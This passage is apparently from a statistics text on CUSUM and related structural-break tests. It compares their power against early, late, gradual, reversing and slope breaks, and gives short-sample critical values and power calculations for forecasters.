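Estima's code uses the regression's own standard error, as in the first row. The formulas in the Stata manual and the 2002 strucchange paper use the spread of the recursive residuals around their average, as in the second row. For the OLS test, the strucchange paper divides by n − k, and Krämer and Sibbertsen divide by n. The Stata manual's formula leaves the first k residuals out of the variance, although the running sum includes them.

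In a sample of several hundred observations without a break, these versions would give nearly the same p-value. With twelve observations, the p-values range from 0.02 to 0.25. A researcher who reports a CUSUM result from a short sample should therefore state which residuals, variance estimate and regression lags were used.

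## Which breaks the tests detect

The OLS-CUSUM test rejects stability in the worked series, but the recursive CUSUM test does not. Much of the disagreement is due to the break's position, two thirds of the way through the sample. Power also depends on whether the change is abrupt or gradual, which coefficients change, and how the researcher estimates the error variance.

### Early and late breaks

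Suppose the mean of a series rises by d at break fraction τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. Before the break, the recursive residuals add only noise to the running sum. The first residual after the break averages about d, and later ones are smaller on average because the forecast includes more post-break observations. Once a fraction r of the sample has been observed, with r > τ, the expected residual is d × τ/r. In the worked series, the last forecast error is 3 × 8/11 = 2.18.

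An early break leaves many residuals after it, but the forecast soon adapts. A late break leaves large residuals, but only a few of them. Added up, they bring the expected recursive path at the end of the sample to

(d√n/σ) × τ|ln τ|

which is largest for a break at 1/e, or 37 percent of the sample, as Chu, Hornik and Kuan (1992), in *Mosum Tests for Parameter Constancy*, point out. The expected OLS path peaks at the break date, at a height of (d√n/σ) × τ(1 − τ). That is largest at mid-sample, and it is the same for a break at one tenth as for a break at nine tenths.

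The two tests have different boundaries, so the heights are not directly comparable. The table shows how large d must be, in multiples of σ/√n, for the expected path to just reach the 5 percent boundary. The calculation ignores noise and treats σ as known.

| Break fraction | Recursive CUSUM | OLS-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
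| 0.9 | 30.0 | 15.1 |

The recursive test detects breaks better than the OLS test only when they fall in roughly the first 18 percent of the sample. Simulations by Chu and his coauthors agree with this, using samples of 200 observations, a mean shift of 0.6σ and a 10 percent significance level. For a break one tenth of the way through the sample, the recursive test rejected the hypothesis of no break in 63 percent of samples and the OLS test in 35 percent. The rejection rates for the recursive and OLS tests were 79 and 82 percent for a break at two tenths, 72 and 99 percent at mid-sample, and 12 and 38 percent at nine tenths.

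Otto and Breitung ran a similar experiment at the 5 percent level, with 200 observations, a mean shift of 0.8σ and 100,000 simulated samples. They compared the recursive test with their own backward CUSUM test and with the sup-Wald test. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* reports these rejection rates, in percent:

| Break fraction | Recursive CUSUM | Backward CUSUM | Sup-Wald |
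|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.4 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 0.6 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 56.4 | 46.9 |

When the break comes nine tenths of the way through the sample, the recursive test rejects in 5.8 percent of samples, hardly more often than when there is no break. Forecasters most need to detect these late breaks, because a recent break affects the next forecast more than an earlier one does.

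#### Summing from the end

The backward CUSUM test uses the same recursive residuals but adds them up from the last observation towards the first. If there was a recent break, the sum therefore includes the residuals that show the break before the earlier ones that add only noise. After m residuals, the researcher compares the scaled sum with 0.948 × (1 + 2m/(n − k)). The critical value is the same as for the forward test because, when there is no break, the path of the sum has the same distribution in either direction.

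In the worked series, the last four recursive residuals sum to 9.85. Dividing by the same scaling factor, 5.477, gives 1.80. The boundary function after four of eleven residuals is 1.73, so the ratio is 1.04. This is the largest ratio at any date, and it exceeds the critical value of 0.948. The forward test gave 0.70 with the same residuals and variance estimate, so only the order of summing changed the result.

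The OLS-CUSUM test gives the same result run backward or forward. OLS residuals sum to zero, so the sum of the residuals after any date is minus the sum up to that date, and the largest absolute value is the same in both directions.

#### The outermost observations

The sup-Wald test usually excludes candidate dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, because a regression on very few observations is unreliable. In the simulations above, the breaks one tenth and nine tenths of the way through the sample were therefore outside the range it searched. The test could still reject the hypothesis of no break by placing the break at the nearest date in that range, but it had less power.

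Horváth, Miller and Rice (2021), in *Detecting early or late changes in linear models with heteroscedastic errors*, built a test for breaks near the start or end of the sample. The usual CUSUM test multiplies the difference between the coefficients before and after each date by a weight that falls to zero at both ends. Their statistic drops this weight and leaves out only about √n observations at each end. With 400 observations, that is 20 at each end, compared with 60 under 15% trimming.

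In a mean-only model with 400 observations and a break after the twentieth, the expected OLS-CUSUM path reaches its boundary only if the mean shifts by at least 1.4σ. A shift of about 0.6σ is enough for the unweighted statistic. That statistic has less power against breaks in the middle of the sample, so a forecaster who uses it should have some reason to suspect a break near the start or end. Leaving out more observations at the ends raises its power, as long as the break stays inside the range tested.

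### Gradual change

The step in the worked series is the easiest shape for a CUSUM test to detect. Suppose instead that the mean rises steadily by a total of d from the first observation to the last.

The OLS path at position r is √n/σ times the difference between the accumulated mean up to r and r times the full-sample total. If the mean steps from 0 to d at mid-sample, the accumulated mean at r = ½ is 0 and half the full-sample total is d/4, so the path is d√n/(4σ) away from zero. If the mean instead drifts steadily from 0 to d, it equals d × s at position s. The accumulated mean at r = ½ is then d/8 and half the total is again d/4, so the path is only d√n/(8σ) away from zero.

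The drift therefore produces a peak half as high as the step's. To reach the same height, the drift must be twice as large in total or, because the height grows with √n, the sample must be four times as long. With 100 observations and a total change of 0.6σ, the expected peak is 1.5 for the step, above the critical value of 1.358, and 0.75 for the drift.

Few changes take up the whole sample, though, and a transition that lasts for only part of it reduces power much less. Chu's simulations included a mean that rose linearly by 0.4σ, starting at 30 percent of a sample of 200. The OLS-CUSUM test rejected 76 percent of the time when the rise ended at 50 percent of the sample and 63 percent when it ended at 90 percent, compared with 82 percent for an abrupt shift of the same size at mid-sample. The recursive test had much lower power, rejecting 45, 26 and 40 percent of the time in the same three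 cases.

#### Tests built for drifting coefficients

Some tests have a gradually changing coefficient as their alternative hypothesis. Nyblom's test is designed for coefficients that follow a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. A random walk is an example, and so is a coefficient that jumps once at an unknown date. Hansen extended the test to regressions and applied it to US output growth.

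For a single coefficient the statistic is

L = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / (nV)

Here Sₜ is the running sum of the products of the OLS residuals and the predictor, and V is the sum of the squares of those products. In the mean-only model the predictor is 1, so Sₜ is the ordinary OLS-CUSUM total. L averages the squared path over all dates, while the CUSUM test uses only the peak. A drift produces a lower path than a step of the same size, but its top is broad and rounded, so averaging partly makes up for the lower height. A steady drift has to be about 1.6 times as large as a mid-sample step to have the same effect on L, compared with twice as large for the OLS-CUSUM statistic.

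In the worked series, the squared running totals add up to 287 and V is 30, so L = 287/(12 × 30) = 0.80. The 5 percent critical value is 0.470 and the 1 percent value is 0.748.

Lin and Teräsvirta (1994) instead let the coefficients change smoothly over time and approximate the curve with a polynomial, so the test becomes an ordinary F test on the predictors multiplied by time, time squared and so on. In the mean-only model, the simplest version adds a linear trend. On the worked series this gives F = 15.4, above the critical value of 4.96, even though the series contains an abrupt step and no trend. A rejection by a test for gradual change is therefore not evidence that the change was gradual.

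Elliott and Müller proposed a third test, qLL, in 2006. Perron and Yamamoto set out its steps in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change* (2012). The researcher multiplies the OLS residuals by the predictor and divides by an estimate of their long-run standard deviation. A filter then removes slow movements. If the coefficient has drifted, the filtered series varies much less than the original, and the statistic, which is based on the difference, becomes strongly negative. For one coefficient, the test rejects at the 5 percent level when the statistic is below −8.36. Elliott and Müller showed that the test has close to the highest possible power against many patterns of small changes.

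Perron and Yamamoto simulated 100 observations in which the coefficient followed a random walk, jumped once, or jumped every 20 observations. When the researcher knew that the errors were uncorrelated, the qLL test had the highest power against very small random changes, but only slightly higher than the sup-Wald test's. For larger changes, all the tests performed about equally. A forecaster who suspects a gradual change therefore loses little power by using the sup-Wald test, even though it assumes a single abrupt break.

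*Functional estimation and change detection for nonstationary time series* (Mies, 2021) presents a way to test whether one feature of a series is constant while others may change, either smoothly or in jumps. It uses a bootstrap to obtain critical values. A test of the variance, for example, can allow for a moving mean. This addresses a weakness of the ordinary CUSUM tests, which can reject because of a shift in the error variance.

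### Changes that reverse

When a relationship changes and then returns to its earlier form, we call it a regime shift rather than a structural break. A forecaster may still want to find such a shift in past data, for example to decide whether to keep the observations from that period.

Suppose the mean rises by d at 30 percent of the sample and returns to its original level at 80 percent. The full-sample mean is then d/2 above the original level. In units of d√n/σ, the OLS path falls to −0.15 by the first change, climbs to 0.10 by the second and returns to zero. Its largest distance from zero is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a lasting break of the same size at mid-sample.

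A MOSUM (moving sum) test adds up the residuals in a window of fixed length that moves along the sample. If the window covers half the sample, one position lies exactly over the raised stretch, and the sum there is 0.25. Chu and his coauthors derived critical values for this window length. For OLS residuals the 5 percent value is 1.512, somewhat higher than the CUSUM's 1.358, but the larger sum outweighs the higher critical value. In simulations with 200 observations, a rise of 0.6σ and a 10 percent level, the OLS-MOSUM test rejected 97 percent of the time, the OLS-CUSUM test 79 percent and the recursive CUSUM test 74 percent. When the mean jumped 30 percent of the way through the sample and then declined gradually to its old level by 90 percent, the rates were 66, 39 and 40 percent.

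For a single lasting break, however, the OLS-CUSUM test has more power than the MOSUM test at every break date. Its path peaks at τ(1 − τ), which is never below the MOSUM peak of half the smaller of τ and 1 − τ, and its critical value is lower. On the worked series, the largest sum of six consecutive OLS residuals is 6 in absolute value, which gives a MOSUM statistic of 1.05, well below the critical value of 1.512.

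### Changes in the slope

Both CUSUM tests add up residuals, so they respond only to changes that push the residuals in one direction on average. When the intercept changes by a and the slope by b, the average residual after the break changes by

a + b × (average of x)

If the predictor x averages zero and only its slope changes, the break doesn't change the average residual, because positive and negative values of x produce errors of opposite sign that cancel in the running sum. The errors can also cancel when x has a nonzero mean. For example, if x averages 1, a rise of 1 in the intercept and a fall of 1 in the slope leave the average residual unchanged. In both cases, the vector of coefficient changes is orthogonal to the mean of the regressors. Econometricians call this the orthogonality problem.

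A small example without noise shows how the OLS-CUSUM test can miss a change in slope. The regressor x alternates between 1 and −1 for twelve periods. For the first eight periods y is always 3, and after that y = 3 + 3x, so the last four values are 6, 0, 6 and 0. A regression on the whole sample estimates an intercept of 3 and a slope of 1. Its residuals alternate between −1 and 1 for the first eight observations, and the last four are 2, −2, 2 and −2. Their running total never gets further from zero than 2, so the OLS-CUSUM statistic is only about 0.4 and the test does not detect the change in slope from 0 to 3.

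If we multiply each residual by x before adding, the products are −1 for the first eight observations and 2 for the last four. The running total now falls to −8 at the break and returns to zero, as in the worked series. With the variance estimated from the products, the statistic is 1.63, above the critical value of 1.358.

Tests that accumulate scores, the products of the residuals and a predictor, solve the orthogonality problem. A test that uses only one predictor's scores can still miss some changes, but a test that uses the scores of all the predictors, including the constant, can detect any change. Jiang and Kurozumi (2017), in *Power Properties of the Modified CUSUM Tests*, proved this for two versions. One combines the running sums into a single quadratic form, and the other takes the largest of them after making them uncorrelated. Neither version was better in every setting. In their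 simulations, both had much more power than the ordinary test when the change was orthogonal to the mean of the regressors, and about the same power when it was not.

A score-based CUSUM test can detect slope changes with only a small increase in its critical value. In Otto and Breitung's table for the largest running sum of scores, the 5 percent critical value rises from 0.947 with one coefficient to 1.034 with two and 1.214 with ten. They also simulated a predictor with mean zero whose slope jumped from 0 to 0.8. With 200 observations and a break at 40 percent of the sample, the score-based recursive test rejected in 93 percent of samples and the score-based backward test in 99.9 percent. An ordinary CUSUM test rejects no more often in this case than it would without a break.

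Chu and his coauthors suggest a simpler fix: subtracting a constant from the predictors so that they no longer average zero. This cannot help if the regression has an intercept, because the intercept absorbs the constant and the residuals stay the same.

Tests that compare coefficients directly also avoid the problem. They include the sup-Wald test and the test of Horváth and his coauthors for early and late breaks. In *A new test for structural stability in the linear regression model*, Ploberger, Krämer and Kontrus (1989) developed another, which tracks the estimated coefficients as the sample grows. They found it compared favorably with both the CUSUM test and the CUSUM of squares.

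### Why larger breaks can be harder to detect

Most theoretical comparisons of power use breaks that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. If the break stayed fixed, the power of any reasonable test would approach 100 percent, so the limit would be the same for all of them. When the break shrinks at this rate, power approaches a limit between the test's false positive rate and 100 percent. Researchers can rank tests by this limit, which is called local power.

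*The Local Power of the CUSUM and CUSUM of Squares Tests* (Ploberger and Krämer, 1990) shows that the CUSUM of squares test has local power equal to its size against a wide class of coefficient changes, so it detects them no better than chance. The ordinary CUSUM test does better unless the change is orthogonal to the mean of the regressors.

The weakness of this theory is that a shrinking break has no effect on the estimated error variance in the limit, while a real break increases it. In the worked series, the squared residuals around the two separate means give a variance of 6/10 = 0.6. The OLS-CUSUM test uses the residuals around one common mean, so the break raises the variance estimate to 2.73 as well as raising the running total. With a variance of 0.6, the statistic would be 2.98 instead of 1.40.

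Deng and Perron (2007), in *A Non-local Perspective on the Power Properties of the CUSUM*, therefore kept the size of the break in their approximations. They found that power can behave very differently depending on whether the errors are correlated, whether the regression contains lags of y, and, for the CUSUM of squares, whether the researcher corrects for non-normal errors. In some of these cases power first rises with the size of the break and then falls towards zero, a pattern called non-monotonic power. Vogelsang (1998), in *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean*, had earlier found it in a range of tests for a mean shift.

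#### The long-run variance

This problem arises most often when correcting for autocorrelation. A break in the mean looks like autocorrelation, so a large break raises every estimated autocovariance. The popular rule that Donald Andrews proposed in 1991 for choosing the number of lags also uses more lags when the autocorrelation is stronger. The break therefore inflates the estimated long-run variance both by raising the autocovariances and by adding more of them to the sum.

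The table shows the effect for a mean-only model with 200 observations, uncorrelated errors and a break at mid-sample. It gives the expected OLS-CUSUM statistic, calculated using the expected value of each variance and covariance.

| Size of break | Statistic without correction | Lags the rule selects | Statistic with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2σ | 5.0 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4σ | 6.3 | 17 | 1.7 |
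| 8σ | 6.9 | 39 | 1.2 |

Without the correction, the statistic keeps rising as the break grows. With it, a break of 1σ is clearly significant, but the statistic for a break of 8σ falls below 1.358, even though the break is obvious on a plot. Jiang and Kurozumi proved a general version of this result. The correction makes their statistics grow more slowly with the sample size, and in a regression on a constant alone the corrected statistics also shrink as the break grows.

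Breaks this large do occur. Perron and Yamamoto use the US real interest rate from 1961 to 1986. Earlier studies by Perron with Garcia and with Bai found that its mean shifted by 0.95 points in 1966, 2.67 points in 1972 and 7.44 points in 1980. The residuals around a single mean have a first-order autocorrelation of 0.63, so a careful researcher would apply the correction. The qLL test then gives −6.51, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level, but the sup-Wald test gives 74.5, well above its critical value of 8.85.

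It does not help to test for autocorrelation first and correct only if the test finds it. The break itself makes the residuals look autocorrelated, so the researcher applies the correction in just the cases where it does the most damage. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, the power of the qLL test under this two-step procedure rose at first and then dropped quickly as the changes grew.

#### Lagged values of y

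Adding lags to the regression, the usual alternative to correcting the variance, can cause the same problem. A shift in the mean pushes the estimated coefficient on the lagged value towards 1. A model with a coefficient near 1 predicts roughly the latest value, so it makes one large error at the break and small errors afterwards, and the running sum accumulates little.

Perron and Yamamoto tested the intercept of a regression of euro-area inflation from 1970 to 2005 on the previous quarter's inflation and the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output). The qLL statistic was −5.3, again not significant, and the sup-Wald statistic was 129. In their simulations, Nyblom's test lost power in the same way, both with lags and with a corrected variance.

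The recursive CUSUM test sometimes loses only part of its power. Otto and Breitung simulated a regression with one lag, in which the true coefficient on the lag is 0.5 and the intercept shifts by 0.8σ at 60 percent of the sample. The recursive CUSUM test, applied to the intercept alone, rejected the hypothesis of no break 47 percent of the time, while the backward CUSUM and sup-Wald tests each rejected it about 99 percent of the time.

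#### Remedies

The sup-Wald test keeps its power as the break grows because it estimates the variance after fitting separate coefficients on each side of the candidate date. At the true date, the break is no longer in the residuals. Its relation to the OLS-CUSUM test is simple in the mean-only model. For a split after observation t, the Wald statistic is

Sₜ² ÷ [t(n − t)/n] ÷ s²

where Sₜ is the same running total of OLS residuals and s² is the variance around the two separate means. In the worked series this is 64 ÷ 2.667 ÷ 0.6 = 40, the value that the Chow test gave at the same date. The sup-Wald test thus starts from the CUSUM path but adjusts its height for the date and scales it by a variance that the break has not inflated.

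The same idea can fix the CUSUM test. *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power* replaces the OLS residuals in the variance estimate with residuals from a nonparametric regression, which lets the mean move over time. Crainiceanu and Vogelsang, in *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice*, trace the problem to combining a data-based lag length with residuals that assume a stable mean. Some fixed lag lengths avoid it, so fixing a modest number of lags in advance gives some protection, but too few lags bring back the false rejections that the correction was meant to prevent.

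Tests that look for worsening forecasts instead of a change in coefficients can also have non-monotonic power. Perron and Yamamoto later compared such tests and found that only two had power that rose steadily with the size of the change in every design, and only when the researcher kept the estimation window fixed.

### Choosing a test

On the worked series, with the error variance estimated from the squared residuals around zero where a test needs it, the tests disagree:

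| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive CUSUM | 0.70 | 0.948 | No |
| Backward CUSUM | 1.04 | 0.948 | Yes |
| OLS-CUSUM | 1.40 | 1.358 | Yes |
| OLS-MOSUM, half-sample window | 1.05 | 1.512 | No |
| Nyblom–Hansen | 0.80 | 0.470 | Yes |
| Sup-Wald | 40 | 8.68 | Yes |

The table is based on only twelve observations, so it illustrates how the tests differ but is not strong evidence of a break. It also shows how easily a researcher could run several tests and report the one that agrees with a prior view. Each extra test adds a chance of a false rejection, so the forecaster should choose a test before seeing the results, according to the kind of change they suspect.

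For a regression whose coefficients may have changed in an unknown way and at an unknown date, the sup-Wald test is the best default. It detects changes in the slopes as well as the intercept, loses little power when the change is gradual, and still detects large breaks. It needs enough observations on both sides of every candidate date, and in short samples its critical values should come from a bootstrap. A forecaster who suspects several breaks can use Bai and Perron's UDmax test, which allows for more than one break and performed best overall in Perron and Yamamoto's simulations.

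The backward CUSUM test is suited to a suspected recent change, unless only a handful of observations have arrived since, in which case the test of Horváth and his coauthors is the better choice. The recursive CUSUM test, the usual software default, is a poor choice for recent changes and better suited to a suspected change near the start of the data, for example because early measurements were unreliable. The OLS-CUSUM test works well for a single shift in the level in the middle of the data, and its plot is easy to read.

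A MOSUM test is more likely than a CUSUM test to detect a temporary change in the relationship, especially if its window is about as long as the change. A forecaster who suspects a change in a slope needs the sup-Wald test or a score-based CUSUM, especially when the predictor fluctuates around zero, as growth rates and asset returns often do. When the errors are strongly autocorrelated, a non-rejection from a CUSUM test with an automatic variance correction is weak evidence of stability until the forecaster has looked at a plot of the series.

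## Reading a test that finds no break in a short sample

With twenty or forty observations, a CUSUM test that does not reject is weak evidence of stability, even if the errors are uncorrelated and the test is suitable, because only a large break would have been likely to cause a rejection. Samples this short are common in forecasting, since forty observations are ten years of quarterly data.

### How large a break has to be

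In the mean-only model, a step of size d at mid-sample gives the OLS-CUSUM path an expected peak of d√n/(4σ), and a steady drift with the same total change gives half as much. These peaks treat σ as known, but the break also inflates the estimated variance, by about d²/4 for a mid-sample step and d²/12 for a drift. If δ = d/σ is the size of the break in error standard deviations, the expected peak for the step is about

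(δ√n/4) / √(1 + δ²/4)

Setting this equal to 1.358 and solving for δ gives the smallest step whose expected path reaches the 5 percent boundary. The table shows this step size and the corresponding sizes for a step nine tenths of the way through the sample and for a steady drift.

| Observations | Step at mid-sample | Step at nine tenths | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | no size is enough | 3.4 |
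| 40 | 0.95 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The test's power against a break of the size shown is roughly one half, because noise is about as likely to keep the path's peak below the boundary as to push it above. The figures are approximate because they use average values of the running total and the variance, and ignore the chance that the path crosses at a neighbouring date, which raises power somewhat.

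Suppose only the mean shifts in the US growth regression whose residuals had a standard error of 2.39 percentage points. With five years of quarterly data, a mid-sample shift must exceed 3.5 points, more than the economy's average growth rate, for the test to have a 50% chance of detecting it. The shift must exceed 2.3 points with ten years of data and 1.3 points with twenty-five.

The test loses power quickly as the sample shrinks. With normal errors, the noncentral t distribution gives the chance that the CUSUM path is past the boundary at the break date. For a step of one standard deviation in the middle of the sample, that chance is about 17 percent with 20 observations, 58 percent with 40 and 83 percent with 60.

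Simulations also show that tests often miss large breaks, even with 100 observations. El-Shagi and Giesen changed the slope of a regression at mid-sample. Their largest breaks were so big that a t-test at the known date would reject at about the 0.1 percent level. At the 10 percent level, the recursive CUSUM test detected these breaks about 25 percent of the time and the OLS-CUSUM test about 50 percent. This design put the CUSUM tests at some disadvantage because they respond only to the change in the average residual. But even the best tests in the study detected the break less than 40 percent of the time when the significance level was set to the p-value that the known-date test would give.

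Short samples can reveal breaks that are large relative to the noise. *Some methods for testing the homogeneity of rainfall records* reports strong signs of a shift in the mean in many 30-year Dutch rainfall records.

### The ceiling on the statistic

The table has no entry for a late step in a sample of 20 because the OLS-CUSUM statistic has an upper limit. To derive it in the mean-only model, split the sample after any observation t, let τ = t/n, and let D be the difference between the averages of the two parts. The running total at t is nτ(1 − τ)D in absolute value. The squared residuals around the overall mean add up to

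(squared residuals around the two separate averages) + nτ(1 − τ)D²

The first term cannot be negative, so σ̂² is at least nτ(1 − τ)D²/(n − 1). Dividing the running total by σ̂√n then cancels D, and the path at t can never be further from zero than

√((n − 1)τ(1 − τ))

With 20 observations, two of them after the jump, the ceiling on the CUSUM path at the jump is √(19 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.31, below the 5 percent critical value of 1.358. As the jump grows, the noise becomes negligible and the whole path approaches a triangle that peaks at 1.31. The probability of rejection then falls to zero, even though the jump is obvious in a plot. With three observations after the jump, the ceiling rises to 1.56, but the jump must exceed four standard deviations for a 50 percent chance of detection. With only one, the ceiling is below 1 in a sample of any length. The test can never reject at the 5 percent level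 with eight or fewer observations.

The worked series shows how the ceiling rises as observations arrive after the break:

| Observations so far | Path at the break date | Ceiling there |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

If a forecaster had run the test after the tenth observation, the break could not have caused a rejection, so the lack of a rejection would have been no evidence about whether there was a break.

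The recursive CUSUM test has a similar limit. If the last four values of the worked series had risen by 300 instead of 3, its statistic would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.66. With the variance taken around the average residual, it would have been 0.83, still below the critical value of 0.948. When the forecaster estimates the variance around zero, the test divides the sum of the residuals by the square root of their sum of squares. For m residuals this ratio is at most √m, and the boundary at the end of the sample is 3 × 0.948 = 2.84. After a very large jump near the end, the test therefore needs at least nine later observations before it can reject.

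### Critical values for short samples

Part of the lost power comes from the critical value, because 1.358 is right only for a very long sample. Buishand, in *The analysis of homogeneity of long-term rainfall records in the Netherlands*, used cumulative deviations from the mean to look for shifts in 24 long rainfall records. An R data set by Gama credits that report for the following critical values, which apply to the OLS-CUSUM statistic in the mean-only model with the variance estimate divided by n:

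| Observations | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Long-sample limit | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.63 |

With a critical value of 1.36, the test's true size is below 2 percent for 20 observations and below 1 percent for 10. The correct critical value for 20 observations is 1.22, which lowers the smallest detectable mid-sample step from 1.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. It also lets the test detect a jump that happened two periods ago, but only if the jump is about seven standard deviations or larger.

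For the worked series, dividing the variance by 12 gave a statistic of 1.46 and a p-value of 0.03 from the long-sample distribution. The statistic exceeds the 1 percent critical values for both 10 and 20 observations. Summing the exact probabilities over the eleven possible dates puts the p-value below 0.002 if the errors are independent and normal. The rejection is therefore much stronger than the long-sample p-value indicates, and the test would have rejected one observation earlier.

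Tables like this one exist because, with normal errors, the statistic's distribution doesn't depend on the unknown mean or variance. Dufour and Ghysels (1996) describe other stability tests with this property, and simulation gives their exact small-sample distributions too. The R function *br.test*, which Quantargo documents, simulates 20,000 samples to get a p-value for the range of the path, the distance between its highest and lowest points. Tanizaki uses simulation to replace the approximate boundaries of the recursive CUSUM and CUSUM of squares tests, and notes that the method extends to non-normal errors.

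With lags of y among the predictors, the test statistic's distribution depends on an unknown coefficient, so a single table of critical values cannot be used. Dufour and Kiviet (1996), in *Exact tests for structural change in first-order dynamic models*, handle one lag by building an exact confidence set for its coefficient and combining the tests over the values in the set. Their method covers both the CUSUM and the CUSUM of squares. Inder and Kang (1992), in *A New Test for Structural Change in Dynamic Models*, use an approximation that becomes accurate as the errors get smaller, so it does not rely on a long sample. In their simulations of regressions with lags, their test had somewhat more power than the CUSUM test.

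Most forecasters will find it easier to use a bootstrap that draws the errors for each artificial sample from the residuals of the regression without a break. The correction can make a test reject more or less often. It makes the OLS-CUSUM test reject more often in a short sample, but it made the sup-Wald result in Hansen's GDP regression insignificant.

### Simulating the power of one's own test

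The table of detectable sizes covers a regression on a constant with uncorrelated errors. For any other regression, the forecaster can simulate the test's power by following the bootstrap steps with a break added to the artificial data.

To simulate samples with a break, the forecaster keeps the actual sample length and predictors, generates errors with the estimated variance and autocorrelation, and changes the coefficients by a chosen amount at a chosen date. The share of these samples in which the test rejects the hypothesis of no break estimates its power against that break. With 2,000 samples, the standard error of a rejection rate near 50 percent is about 1.1 percentage points. The forecaster then varies the size of the break until the test rejects in, say, 80 percent of samples, and does the same for a recent break date.

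If the real data contain a break, the residuals from a regression that ignores it are too large, which makes the test's simulated power too low. Estimating the error variance separately on each side of a suspected break date avoids this. The size of the simulated break should be based on what would matter in use, such as the critical break size for forecasting. Using the break estimated from the same data is circular, because a small estimate leads to both a non-rejection and low simulated power.

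A report should give the smallest detectable break beside the test result. A reader who sees only "No break found (OLS-CUSUM, 20 observations)" may conclude that the relationship is stable. They are much less likely to conclude that if the report adds that the test had only an even chance of finding a mid-sample shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

### Testing whether a break is small enough to ignore

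Power calculations describe the test before the data arrive, so a forecaster who wants to learn from the data that a break is not large has to change the null hypothesis. Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, note that the usual test does not control the chance of missing a break, so nobody can quantify the uncertainty in later work that assumes stability. They replace "no change" with "a change of at most Δ", where Δ is the largest change the analyst is willing to ignore.

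Their statistic for a shift in the mean estimates the squared shift from the running totals Sₜ:

M² = [3 / (τ̂(1 − τ̂))²] × (1/n) Σ (Sₜ/n)²

where τ̂ is the position of the highest point of the path. The test concludes that the shift exceeds Δ, at the 5 percent level, if M² is at least Δ² + 1.645v/√n, where v is an estimated standard deviation. Swapping the two hypotheses gives the result a forecaster wants after a non-rejection. If M² is at most Δ² − 1.645v/√n, the data are evidence that the shift is smaller than Δ, with a 5 percent chance of error.

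In the worked series, the squared running totals add up to 287, so M² is 10.1, and v is 10.3. The first version shows that the shift is larger than 2.3, and the swapped version shows that it is smaller than 3.9. With only twelve observations, these bounds just illustrate the arithmetic. Dette and Wied simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 observations. At 200, strong autocorrelation made the test's size inaccurate. When the noise was five times the size of the shift, the test had essentially no power, and the date of the change was hard to estimate.

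A sample of 20 can rule out very little, even when the date of the possible break is known. If that date is at mid-sample, the difference between the averages before and after it has a standard error of 0.45σ. Showing at the 5 percent level that the shift is smaller than one standard deviation requires an estimated difference below about 0.23σ. Even if there is no shift, this happens only about 40 percent of the time. But with this test, a forecaster who has an uninformative sample correctly concludes that a large break is possible, rather than that there is no break. *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs) develops a test of the same kind for gradual changes.

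### Getting more information

Higher-frequency data help less than the number of observations suggests. Suppose a forecaster replaces 20 annual averages with 240 independent monthly values. There are twelve times as many observations, but each is √12 times as noisy, so the expected running total relative to the noise is unchanged. The variance estimate does improve, because the break is now small relative to the monthly noise, but the detectable mid-sample step falls only from 1.5 to 1.2 annual standard deviations. The gain is larger for a shift two years old, where a shift of about 3.5 annual standard deviations becomes detectable, while no shift of any size was detectable in the annual data.

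Related series can be used to reduce the noise. Leander and Buishand, in *Rainfall Generator for the Meuse Basin*, tested annual rainfall at each station after subtracting the average of the other stations in its group. This removes weather that affects all the stations but keeps a change at one station, such as a new site for the rain gauge. If a series and its reference have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation 0.45 times that of the original series, so a break of one standard deviation in the original becomes a break of 2.2 standard deviations in the difference. Subtraction also removes any break shared by all the series, so a forecaster who subtracts the average inflation of neighbouring countries from one country's inflation would miss a worldwide change. If the forecaster suspects a common break, averaging the series is better. With ten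 series and independent errors, this cuts the noise by a factor of 3.2, though correlated errors reduce the gain.

A longer history is not always more informative. At the Belgian station of Thimister, the OLS-CUSUM statistic was 1.39 for 1928 to 1998, below the 1 percent critical value of 1.53. For 1946 to 1998 it was 2.07, above the critical value of 1.52. Over the longer period, the CUSUM path went far from zero on both sides, as it does when a series shifts one way and later back, and its largest deviation was smaller.

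A test can detect a smaller break if you know when the break might have happened. With 20 observations and a candidate date at mid-sample, a Chow test has an even chance of finding a shift of 0.9 standard deviations, while the OLS-CUSUM test needs a shift of 1.5 for the same chance. If the candidate date is two observations from the end, the Chow test has an even chance of finding a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, but the OLS-CUSUM test cannot reject at all. The date has to come from outside the series, such as the day a new tax took effect, and not from the plot.

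Raising the significance level is the easiest remedy. With 20 observations, the usual 10 percent critical value of 1.22 is the correct 5 percent value, so a forecaster who uses it is running a 5 percent test. A true 10 percent test uses 1.10 and lowers the detectable mid-sample step to 1.1 standard deviations. This is reasonable when missing a break would be worse than a false alarm, provided the forecaster sets the level before running the test.

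### False breaks in short data

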